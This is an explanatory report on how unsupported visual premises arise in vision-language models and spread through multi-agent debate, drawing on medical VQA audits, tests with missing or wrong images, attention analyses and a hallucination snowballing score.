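# How false readings of an image spread through debate between vision-language models

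## How a group of models answers a question about an image

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. One of its main uses is visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a written question about an image. Single models often misread images, so researchers have put them into groups. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more rounds. This is called multi-agent debate, and each model instance is an agent. Debate can correct a mistake, but it can also spread one when an agent describes something the image does not show and the others build on that description. Most measurements of this failure come from medicine, where the images are scans and tissue photographs and the groups imitate a consultation between doctors.

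### A specimen label becomes a surgical clamp

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentAudit*, logged the conversations of six kinds of medical agent team to find where they went wrong. In one case from the study's 2026 revision, the agents were given a pathology photograph and asked whether it showed the petrous portion of the temporal bone, the dense part of the skull base around the inner ear. They had to choose between options A and B, and A was correct. All the agents ran on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3VL. The team used the Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC) design, in which a supervisor agent checks whether the other agents, all acting as general medical experts, agree.

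In round 1, one agent picked A for reasons that the photograph does not support. It described the scene as a "surgical exposure" and mistook a white rectangular specimen label for a "surgical clamp". This mistake makes a dissection after death look like an operation in progress.

MAC's agents read the dialogue so far, so the mention of the clamp stayed in what they read for the rest of the discussion. No agent corrected it. They all ended up agreeing on option B, including the agent that had started with the right answer.

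Gu and colleagues drew this case at random from a pool of checked examples, and a majority of three clinical experts had confirmed the misreading. Their automated auditor flagged an error of this type in about 18% of first-round analyses of image questions. The experts judged only whether the agent had misread the image. The researchers inferred from the log that the clamp then changed the answer from A to B, which is a plausible interpretation but not an experimental result.

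Accuracy in visual question answering (VQA) usually means how often the chosen option matches the reference answer. The agent's choice matched in its first turn, so an accuracy score would not have shown that the problem had already started.

### What the model has to work with

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A vision encoder allows the model to take in images too. The encoder usually divides the image into a grid of small squares and computes a vector for each square. A further layer then converts these vectors to the length the language model expects, and the results are called vision tokens. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, yields 14 × 14 = 196 vision tokens. Many current models accept larger images and merge neighbouring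 squares to limit the number of tokens. The language model then processes the vision tokens, the question and any other text in the prompt as one sequence.

Only some of the vision tokens represent a small object such as a specimen label, and no text identifies what they show. Whether these tokens lead the model to write "label" or "clamp" depends on its training and on everything else in the sequence.

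The tokens influence each other through an operation called attention. For every token the model computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. It compares the query of the token at hand with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

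Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sums run over both vision and text tokens. The weights add up to one, so within a single step, more weight on the text means less on the image. A model repeats this operation in many layers, computing several sets of weights in parallel in each, before it writes the next token. The formula is the same for the token "clamp" in a peer's message and the vision tokens of the white rectangle, so any tendency to favor the image over a sentence about it has to come from training.

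Questions in VQA can be open, such as which side of the heart border is obscured in an X-ray, or closed, such as whether a scan contains the liver. Gu and colleagues used three medical collections. PathVQA has pathology images from textbooks and digital libraries, VQA-RAD has CT, MRI and X-ray images, and SLAKE has radiology images with questions in English and Chinese. They kept only the closed questions, made each one multiple-choice, and ran 100 from each collection through every combination of team design and model. Their software sent the image files to the models without shrinking or compressing them, so it did not itself blur the label in the clamp case.

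### One debate, round by round

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to describe a debate about an image. Its method, EAGLE, adds several things to the plain debate procedure, including rectangles that mark the image regions behind each answer.

In round 1 each agent $a_i$ receives the image $I$ and the question $q$, and produces an answer $y_i$ and a rationale $r_i$ without seeing what the others produce:

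$$(y_i^{(1)}, r_i^{(1)}) = a_i(I, q)$$

A controlling program then collects all the answers and rationales and copies them into the prompts for the next round. Call the collection from round $t-1$ $\mathcal{O}^{(t-1)}$. From round 2 on, each agent computes

$$(y_i^{(t)}, r_i^{(t)}) = a_i(I, q, \mathcal{O}^{(t-1)})$$

In round 2, an agent receives the image, the question, its own answer and rationale from round 1, those of its peers, and an instruction to reconsider. Everything except the image is text. The agent has no other memory of round 1, so it has access to its own earlier reasoning only as text in the prompt, the same form in which it receives its peers' reasoning.

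The agent cannot access its peers' vision tokens or attention weights. In a plain debate, it also gets no indication of which part of the image a peer relied on, or whether the peer relied on the image at all. If a peer mentions a clamp, for example, the agent can compare that sentence with the image, but the procedure does not require it to.

Designs differ in how they present the text to agents. MAC gives them the running dialogue. ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2024) shows each agent its peers' answers in groups, with their explanations. ColaCare and MedAgents simulate a team of specialists, in which one agent condenses the opinions into a single report that the specialists then review.

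Most designs end the debate when the agents agree or when they reach a maximum number of rounds. In MAC, the supervisor decides whether the agents agree. EAGLE has a stricter rule and stops early only if the agents give matching answers and base them on matching image regions. Under a rule that compares only answers, the debate will end even if the agents chose the same answer for incompatible reasons, or for the same false reason.

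Long discussions are rare. Across the three image collections, Gu and colleagues audited 17,245 analyses by individual agents from the first round, 883 from the second and 176 from the third. Part of the drop is because some designs have no second round, and in several designs the agents already comment on each other's work in the first.

### From several opinions to one answer

If the agents still disagree at the end, something has to pick. The simplest way is to count votes. A confidence-weighted vote, which ReConcile uses, counts some votes for more than others, according to how sure each agent declares itself to be. One formula covers both:

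$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$ equals 1 when agent $i$ chose answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. If every weight $w_i$ is 1, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose two agents choose B with a weight of 0.4 each and one chooses A with a weight of 0.9. The majority vote gives B, but the weighted vote gives A by 0.9 to 0.8. Weighting by confidence helps if more confident agents are more often right. An agent that is confident in a false reading of the image will do more damage under a weighted vote than under a majority vote.

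A judge is a model or a person outside the debate who reads the exchange and chooses an answer. Unlike a vote, a judge can in principle side with a lone debater who argues well. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary debate both with a vote and with a judge, as baselines for their own method.

Teams with assigned roles usually use a synthesizer, an agent inside the group that merges the members' views into one conclusion. The members may then accept or reject its draft, and often a separate decision-maker chooses the final answer. The synthesizer has more influence than a vote counter because it chooses which observations go into the text that everyone reads next. Systems differ in whether the judge or synthesizer also receives the image.

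The six designs in the audit combine these elements as follows.

| Design | Who analyses the case | How the team reaches its answer |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | General medical experts without special roles | A supervisor looks for consensus, then either issues the answer or opens another round |
| ReConcile | General medical agents | The agents revise after reading their peers, then hold a confidence-weighted vote |
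| ColaCare | Doctors with preset specialties | A synthesizer drafts a conclusion, the doctors review it, and a decision-maker rules |
| MedAgents | Specialists that the system recruits for the case | A synthesizer writes a joint report, the specialists review it, and a decision-maker finalizes it |
| MDAgents | One agent, a panel or several teams, depending on difficulty | A decision-maker rules on the reports of the experts or team leaders |
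| HealthcareAgent | General doctors | Reviewers check ethics, emergency risk and medical errors, and a decision-maker integrates their comments |

### Why researchers expected fewer errors

The idea of debate between models comes from work on text. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) describes a method in which several instances of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own. The hope was that the instances would make different errors, so that a claim made by only one of them would stand out and be dropped. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) addresses a weakness of self-correction, which is that a model that has become confident in an answer tends to repeat it when told to reflect. An opponent was meant to supply the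 objections that the model does not raise against itself.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. Discussion could improve accuracy further, since an agent with a good reason can persuade even a majority that disagrees.

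Using a group seemed to have a further benefit for images. Wang and colleagues point out that different models can have complementary strengths in perception, with one noticing an object and another a spatial relation. They therefore built their group from three models, Qwen3-VL-32B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternVL3.5-38B. In the audit by Gu and colleagues, one model played every role in a team, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the team design but weakens the case that the team's members are independent. Copies of one model that receive the same image start from the same vision tokens. Their answers can still differ because of different prompts or randomness in word choice, but they all lack any distinction that the encoder fails to make.

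Early work also raised doubts about the move from text to images. *Mediator-Guided Multi-Agent Collaboration among Open-Source Models for Medical Decision-Making* (2025) warns that combining vision-language models blindly can amplify a wrong interpretation. It adds that these models are worse than language models of comparable size at following instructions and at reflecting on their own output, which they must do in a revision round. It proposes using a language model as a mediator, through which several expert vision-language models exchange and reconsider their findings.

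A claim about an image is harder for a peer to check than arithmetic. If an agent writes that 17 × 6 = 112, any peer can redo the multiplication from the text and get 102. To check a sentence about a surgical clamp, a peer has to look at the image again, and if the agents are copies of one model, it does so with the same encoder whose output led to any misreading.

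## What counts as an unsupported visual premise

A visual premise is a statement about what an image shows, used as a reason for an answer. It is unsupported if the image does not show what the statement describes, whether the model invented a detail or misread one that is there. A true statement about a patient is still unsupported if the image does not show it, and so is a false reading that leads to the correct answer.

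*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the revised report on the MedAgentAudit study, provides the closest published criteria. It defines ten failures of medical agent teams, two of which concern how an agent takes in the case. "Factual hallucinations" (F-1.1.1) covers agents that report lesions that do not exist, omit visible abnormalities, confuse anatomical structures or state the opposite of a physical sign. "Modality neglect" (F-1.2.1) covers agents that treat an image question as a text question or evade it by describing background anatomy or imaging artifacts.

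The study's automated auditor is instructed to record a factual hallucination if an agent contradicts the case text, describes a visual feature that is clearly absent (such as a color change in a grayscale X-ray), or confuses left with right or one body part with another. An agent passes if the features it describes are present, "even if their diagnostic significance is debatable".

F-1.1.1 is broader than the unsupported visual premise because it includes errors about text, such as saying a patient has a fever when the notes say there is none. It is also narrower in one respect, because the auditor's instructions require a statement to be false. They therefore do not clearly cover a claim that the image can neither confirm nor refute, such as a remark about the patient's smoking history. The code's definition counts omissions, but the auditor's instructions do not list them, so the automated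 counts may miss some. An omission is not a premise, since the agent has stated nothing. It becomes one when the agent writes that the ventricles of the brain look normal when they are enlarged.

Clinicians can apply the two codes fairly consistently. Two experts who independently coded the same logs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for F-1.1.1 and 0.80 for F-1.2.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

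### Five different errors

An agent introduces an unsupported visual premise when it invents a finding, such as a fracture in an intact bone, or misreads an object, such as a specimen label it takes for a surgical clamp. F-1.1.1 does not separate the two cases. The difference matters to a peer who checks the claim, because after a misreading the peer can re-examine the object in the image.

Modality neglect can occur without a false statement about the image. In one case from Zhu and colleagues, the question was whether a component marked in a diagram shows the fibrils that give amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit, its characteristic staining. An agent running on GLM-4.6V stated the general fact that amyloid fibrils have a pleated-sheet structure and chose the wrong option. It never mentioned the marked component, the arrows or the fibrils in the diagram. Neglect becomes an unsupported visual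 premise only when the agent presents general knowledge as something it has seen.

An agent can also describe the image correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Another agent running GLM-4.6V, asked whether a tumor in a photograph was bloody, said yes because the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist". The reference answer was no. Zhu and colleagues do not dispute the description, but they object that the agent went straight from a layperson's impression to an answer without assessing bleeding or blood vessels.

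Lack of domain knowledge is easiest to recognize when there is no image. In a text-only case, three agents running Qwen-3 diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar found in milk, in an infant who fell ill after starting baby food. All three assumed that baby food introduces lactose. The infant had fed well from birth until weaning, which fits fructose intolerance better. An agent can get an image question wrong for the same reason if it describes a scan correctly but does not know which disease produces the pattern.

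Classifying an error starts with checking whether the agent says anything about the image and, if it does, comparing that description with the image. If the description is accurate, the error is in the inference or the medical knowledge.

### Borderline cases

The clamp was an unsupported premise even while the agent had the right option, because a false reason still counts when the answer is correct. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GPT-4V, an older model, in which more than a third of the correct answers to clinical image challenges came with a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misunderstood the image.

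Inferences stated as observations are harder to classify. Suppose an agent writes that an X-ray "shows pneumonia". The X-ray shows a white area in the lung, and pneumonia is one explanation for it. If the white area is there, it is sensible to judge the agent's premise supported and its conclusion badly worded. If the agent adds a feature that the picture lacks to make pneumonia more convincing, that feature is an unsupported premise. This is consistent with the auditor's instructions, which are to accept a real feature whose significance is open to debate.

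When an image is so ambiguous that experts differ, a flat statement that half of all competent readers would accept is better called contested than unsupported. The agent's mistake is to sound certain. The auditor's instructions are accordingly to pass an agent that says the image is unclear. Even so, the auditor was stricter than the doctors. A majority of three clinical experts confirmed the flag in 13 of 20 analyses that it had marked under F-1.1.1. Reference labels don't settle these disputes, because they often come from written reports. When two radiologists read 200 chest X-ray cases for Lotfinia and colleagues, one matched the labels in 86% of cases and the other in 82%.

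Even a true statement is unsupported if the model could not have read it from the image. Three agents running on GLM-4.6V had to say whether a picture of an enlarged spleen with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, showed hepatitis B virus or liver cancer. All three relied on the association between these diseases. The association is real, but it isn't evidence of what this picture shows, so their answer, which was wrong, would have been unsupported even if it had been right.

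Finally, a question can presuppose something that isn't there. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked models "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an X-ray. A model that names a type of fracture has asserted that there is one, so the premise is now the model's too, even though the questioner introduced it. The only supported response is to reject the presupposition.

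### Why a single model makes such statements

One possible cause is that the vision encoder loses the detail the question depends on, so the language model has to fill the gap from elsewhere.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested how much accuracy models lose when vision tokens are randomly deleted before they reach the language model. It used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. With Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy at a "drop ratio" of 0.75 was only about 3% below the baseline, and at 0.25 both models did slightly better than with the full image. The paper describes the ratio as the share of tokens dropped, but its formula defines it as the share kept, so the result at 0.75 may reflect the loss of only a quarter of the tokens. Random deletion also differs from poor encoding because it leaves some tokens intact across the whole picture, which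 may be enough to recognize a car but not a hairline fracture.

Lotfinia and colleagues made a comparison closer to medical practice. They added a simple statistical classifier for each finding to RAD-DINO, an image encoder for chest X-rays. On 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, this combination reached a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 62.3% for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases with the finding and the accuracy on cases without it, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The X-rays evidently contain usable information that the larger model did not turn into correct answers. It is unclear whether its encoder lost the information or its language model failed to use it. The classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on this specific task.

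The second cause is what models learn to expect from text. They learn to answer image questions from examples that each consist of an image $V$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses in this training if it ignores the image. The training loss of the best possible model without the image exceeds that of the best model with it by

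$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the difference $I$ is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the answer is yes for 90% of questions of some type, the uncertainty before seeing the image is 0.47 bits, so a model that ignores the image loses at most 0.47 bits of information per question. If yes and no were equally common, the maximum would be 1 bit. For questions whose wording gives the answer away, the loss is close to zero, and training barely favors a model that uses the image.

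Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing penalizes a confident answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of image $v$ given question $q$, according to the training data. If this is right, invented images should resemble those in medical collections, which tend to show disease. Asadi and colleagues found a bias toward disease in Gemini-3-Pro. They told the model that an image was attached and asked for a description and a diagnosis, but attached no image. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Most of the diagnoses were diseases, and melanoma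 and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested their explanation by training ten models on extra examples in which the image was blank or wrong and the correct response was to decline. On held-out questions with blank or wrong images, the share of responses that treated the missing evidence as present fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. This supports the idea that the models had lacked examples of missing evidence. The other half of the theory received less support, because training with the loss term they had derived to penalize ignoring the image changed the rate little.

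The third cause is the wording of the prompt. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn dialogues about unedited photographs. They listed facts about each photograph and changed one in a plausible way, for example from a cheetah to a leopard. The third turn introduced the altered fact as a premise. Accuracy fell sharply over turns three to five and recovered in the sixth, when the prompt told the model to look closely at the image again. The recovery indicates that the models still had the visual information they needed.

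Even a harmless instruction can mislead a model if it implies that there is an image. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, covering 20 subjects from chest X-rays to license plates, and sent them to models without any images. On average, the models described nonexistent visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

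### Tests without the image

Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. They distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image it has received. The models they tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, one model reported kidney and another reported heart muscle. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. This measure is somewhat broad, since it would also include a bare guess.

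They also removed the images from six established benchmarks. Four models, run in their reasoning modes, kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The following table shows the accuracy of three of the models on three benchmarks, first with images and then without. The accuracy without images comes from the counts of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report.

| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (clinical images) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
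|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% / 43.8% | 65.5% / 43.9% | 76.0% / 47.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% / 44.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 68.0% / 49.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% / 32.1% | 77.8% / 37.9% | 81.0% / 44.6% |

The first two benchmarks offer five options, so random guessing would give 20%. Asadi and colleagues claim that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images. Their figures contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on the two medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

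To isolate the questions that need an image, they deleted every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without it. Only 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 15.4%. Both numbers exaggerate the problem. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of five-option questions, so the procedure also removes many questions that do require the image. It also keeps questions on which the models are biased toward a wrong option, which lowers the scores.

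Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, leaving out the images. On held-out questions, the model beat the commercial vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on the benchmark's style of question, which the radiologists presumably had not, so the result is better evidence of patterns in the questions than of skill in radiology. The model also wrote explanations that read as if it had examined an X-ray.

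Models do not seem to be simply guessing in these tests. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy dropped on all three benchmarks they compared. They conclude that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present, though they infer this only from its answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) offers some evidence from inside other models. Simple classifiers could predict mirage behavior from their activations with an accuracy of up to 85% for Ovis and 81% for Qwen.

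### Tests with the wrong image

Software could catch a missing image before the model runs. A scan from the wrong patient is harder to notice, and it allows a finer test. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question about a chest X-ray the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one version, the new patient had the same label for the finding the question asked about, and in the other, the opposite label. A model that reads the finding from the image should keep its answer in the first version and change it in the second.

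| System | Correct answers kept, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO with classifiers (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one. The other three vision-language models used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Text doesn't explain all of these unchanged answers, because the RAD-DINO system never receives the question's wording and still failed to change about 40% of its answers. Some X-rays are hard to read, and some labels are probably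 wrong.

The same models responded very differently from one another when given no X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B answered anyway and reproduced 64% of the answers it had got right with the image. Given a photograph of a cat instead, Gemma-4-26B usually responded that the image showed no chest, while Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "no", which a clinician would read as a negative finding.

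Ahmed and colleagues also tested wrong images in ten domains outside chest radiography, including pathology, documents and video frames. They gave the language model that judged the responses a caption of the image actually shown, so a response that accurately described the wrong image did not count as a mirage. People also found these responses hard to classify. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to a wrong image from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 responses to a blank image.

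It is unclear whether newer models do better. Gemini-3-Pro gained more from images than Gemini-2.5-Pro and scored lower without them, and Gemma-4-26B's refusals were appropriate. But Asadi and colleagues found that mirages could be more frequent in the latest version of a model than in its predecessors, and Mistral-Small-4-119B, the largest model in the chest X-ray study, was among the worst. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than when programs called them directly, as agent teams usually do, but not when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. The commercial models tested date from 2025 and have since had successors, so their exact rates may no longer apply.

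### Why accuracy does not reveal a false premise

An accuracy score combines answers that rest on what the image shows with answers that do not. Let $u$ be the share of answers with an unsupported premise, and let $c_s$ and $c_u$ be the accuracy of the supported and unsupported answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-u)\,c_s + u\,c_u$$

Suppose one model relies on unsupported premises in 40% of its answers. It gets half of those right, through luck or general knowledge, and 90% of the rest. Another model relies on them in only 10% of its answers, and gets 20% of those right and 80% of the rest. Both models score 74%, but in a debate the first would give its peers four times as many answers that rely on unsupported premises.

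Depending on the questions, a model can score well without using the image at all. In one part of the chest X-ray study, every finding in the questions was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. A version of MedGemma that received only text scored 91.8% on this part, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B with the X-rays. The models' stated confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked, so it did not help identify those answers.

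Testing a model again without the image helps show whether it used the image, which accuracy alone doesn't show. *JMed48k* (2026) does this for 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams and sorts each model's results by whether it was right only with the image, only without it, in both cases or in neither. A model that is right in both cases may not have needed the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) similarly calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative.

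But a model can rely on an image and still misread it. The agent that described a surgical clamp was apparently responding to the specimen label. If removing the photograph had changed its answer, it would have passed a test of visual reliance. Such tests detect modality neglect, but finding a misreading requires comparing the agent's stated reason with the image.

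## How a false description passes from one model to the next

A false statement about an image can last beyond the turn in which an agent made it. It persists if it stays in the text that later agents read and nobody corrects it. It propagates if another agent adopts it. It snowballs if it leads to further false statements, so the error grows from turn to turn.

Persistence, propagation and snowballing can each happen without the others. If agents leave a peer's false mention of a surgical clamp uncorrected but never use it, the error only persists. If they all repeat the mention and add nothing, it propagates without snowballing. An error can also snowball within a single model, which might mistake a specimen label for a clamp, infer from the clamp that surgeons are operating, and infer from the operation that the patient is alive.

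In the temporal bone case, the false description persisted, since the clamp stayed in the dialogue and no agent objected. It is harder to establish that the description passed from one agent to another, because copies of one model can misread the same object independently. A direct test would run the second agent with and without the first agent's message and compare how often it mentions the clamp.

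### How long an error survives

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether later agents look at the image again. Suppose that one agent makes a false statement and the others read it one after another. Each later agent re-checks the image with probability $r$ and, if it does, catches the error with probability $c$. The error then survives $n$ handoffs with probability

$$S_n = (1 - rc)^n$$

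If the re-checking rate is $r = 0.3$ and the perception accuracy is $c = 0.6$, the error survives each handoff with probability $1 - 0.18 = 0.82$, and it survives five with probability $0.82^5 \approx 0.37$. These values are invented, but whatever the values, accurate perception helps little if agents seldom re-check the image. With perfect perception ($c = 1$) and the same re-checking rate, 17% of errors would still survive five handoffs. With the original perception accuracy and twice the re-checking rate ($r = 0.6$), only 11% would.

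The formula treats the agents' chances of catching the error as independent, which is too optimistic for copies of one model. Suppose any agent that looks always catches the same 60% of errors and never catches the other 40%. The average $c$ is still 0.6, but the share of errors that survive five handoffs rises to $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.50$.

The calculation also assumes that an agent that catches an error removes it for good. In a real discussion, the others may overrule that agent for social reasons unrelated to the image, or an agent may reintroduce the error later. Agents can also "correct" true statements. The formula keeps $r$ constant, although $r$ might fall as the discussion gets longer.

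Errors can snowball when they produce new ones. If each surviving error produces on average $g$ new errors per handoff, the expected number of errors is multiplied by $0.82 \times (1 + g)$ each time. This number shrinks if $g$ is below about 0.22 and grows without limit if $g$ is above that. Modest differences in how readily agents build on a false statement can therefore determine whether a group's errors decrease or accumulate.

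### Attention to the image over twenty turns

*Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes a reason why later agents might neglect the image. In this account, an agent first produces a false description on its own. Later agents receive the description as text, which conveys only a condensed selection of what the image shows, and treat that text as strong evidence. The paper calls the whole process "snowballing", including the part this report calls propagation.

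Yu and colleagues measured how models divided their attention among the vision tokens, the instructions (which include what earlier agents wrote), the system prompt and the model's own output. In their main example, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers yes-or-no questions from POPE. The average share of attention on vision tokens fell by 62%, from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the 10th and 0.063 at the 20th, as attention shifted to the instructions.

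Attention to the image fell by 60% in the middle layer, 21% in the first and 30% in the last. (These figures presumably describe single layers, since an average cannot fall by more than all of its parts.) At the first turn, attention to the image peaked in the middle layers, where earlier research had located most of the exchange between visual and textual information. By the 20th turn, this peak had almost disappeared. Five other models with about 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

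Part of the fall may be dilution, because the procedure in this study lengthens the text with every turn and so spreads attention over more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 vision tokens and 500 text tokens, the image would get two thirds of it. With 2,000 text tokens, the image would get one third, even though the model still weighted every token equally. Dilution alone would not obviously explain why the middle layer lost so much more than the first, so a real shift toward text probably contributes as well, but the published averages do not separate the two effects.

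### Which vision tokens matter

Yu and colleagues then tested which vision tokens the model depends on. They sorted the tokens by how the attention each received changed from layer to layer. Some stayed inactive, some gained attention steadily, some lost it, and a small group had a single peak in the middle layers. The researchers set the internal values of selected tokens to zero in the early, middle or late layers and measured accuracy on POPE again. They zeroed the values instead of deleting the tokens to keep the sequence the same length.

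LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 85.2% with all tokens intact. The table shows its accuracy after the intervention.

| Tokens set to zero | A quarter, early layers | A quarter, middle layers | All, middle layers | All, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 51.8% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 82.6% |
| Inactive | 55.1% | 84.3% | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| Rising attention | 41.9% | 79.4% | 52.3% | 81.6% |
| Falling attention | 41.6% | 78.3% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
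| Single peak | 42.1% | 52.9% | 25.3% | 81.8% |

Every group of vision tokens mattered in the early layers, and hardly any did in the late layers. In the middle layers, the tokens with a single peak mattered most. In the paper's pictured examples, these tokens also lie on the objects the question is about. Their share of all vision tokens fell from 1.22% at the first turn of the discussion to 0.10% at the 20th.

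Some of these accuracies are too low to be explained by missing information alone. A model without access to the picture should get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell to 25.3%. The model was never trained on zeroed values, and they seem to disrupt it in other ways. A comparison with *Seeing without Looking* also suggests this. Random deletions in that paper did LLaVA-1.5-7B little harm on POPE, but when Yu and colleagues zeroed a random quarter of the values in the same model's early layers, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 49.1%.

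The contrast between the groups in the middle layers is more informative because all the groups received the same treatment. It supports the claim that a few tokens carry much of the relevant visual information. But the decline in the number of these tokens adds only weak evidence about what causes snowballing. A token counts as having a peak only if the peak exceeds a threshold, so a general fall in attention to the image will by itself reduce the count.

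### A score for snowballing

Accuracy on the final question does not reveal how far an error traveled, so Yu and colleagues defined a hallucination snowballing score:

$$HS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h_i}{1 + \exp(D/2 - d_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $D$ is the total distance through the group, and $d_i$ is the distance the hallucination has traveled. GPT-5 rates the severity $h_i$ of the hallucination from 0 to 100. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the ratings on POPE, more than 94% of its ratings differed from GPT-5's by less than 10%.

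The fraction gives more weight to errors further along the chain. For four agents in a row, with $D = 4$ and $d_i$ equal to the agent's position, the weights are about 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. If only the first agent makes an error of severity 80, the score is $80 \times 0.27 / 4 \approx 5.4$. If the other three agents repeat it, the score rises to about 48.

On this reading, an error of severity 80 that the last agent introduces scores 17.6, more than three times the score of one that the first agent makes and the second corrects. GPT-5 is told to rate only how severe the hallucination is, not whether the agent inherited it. A high score therefore shows serious errors late in the chain, which could come from propagation or from each agent seeing less.

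Yu and colleagues applied the score to four communication structures. In all four, the agents have equal status and exchange work in pairs. An actor produces an answer, a critic assigned to the connection suggests improvements, and the next actor writes a revised version. The table gives the results on POPE, first without and then with the remedy ViF, and the accuracies are for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

| Structure | How the agents are connected | Accuracy, without / with ViF | Snowballing score, without / with ViF |
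|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One after another | 88.6% / 90.4% | 25.7 / 16.4 |
| Layered | Each layer passes its work to the next layer only | 87.0% / 89.2% | 21.5 / 13.9 |
| Random | Each agent may choose whom to pass its work to | 90.4% / 93.0% | 23.4 / 15.0 |
| Circular | Every agent can reach every other | 91.0% / 93.3% | 29.1 / 17.0 |

The circular structure, which has the most interaction, had the highest (worst) snowballing score, as the researchers expected, but it also had the best accuracy. The layered structure had the lowest snowballing score and the lowest accuracy. More interaction may give agents more chances both to spread errors and to correct them. If so, removing connections to limit the spread would also prevent some corrections.

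Without ViF, performance in the circular structure began to decline at five turns, and after 20 turns the groups did worse than a single agent.

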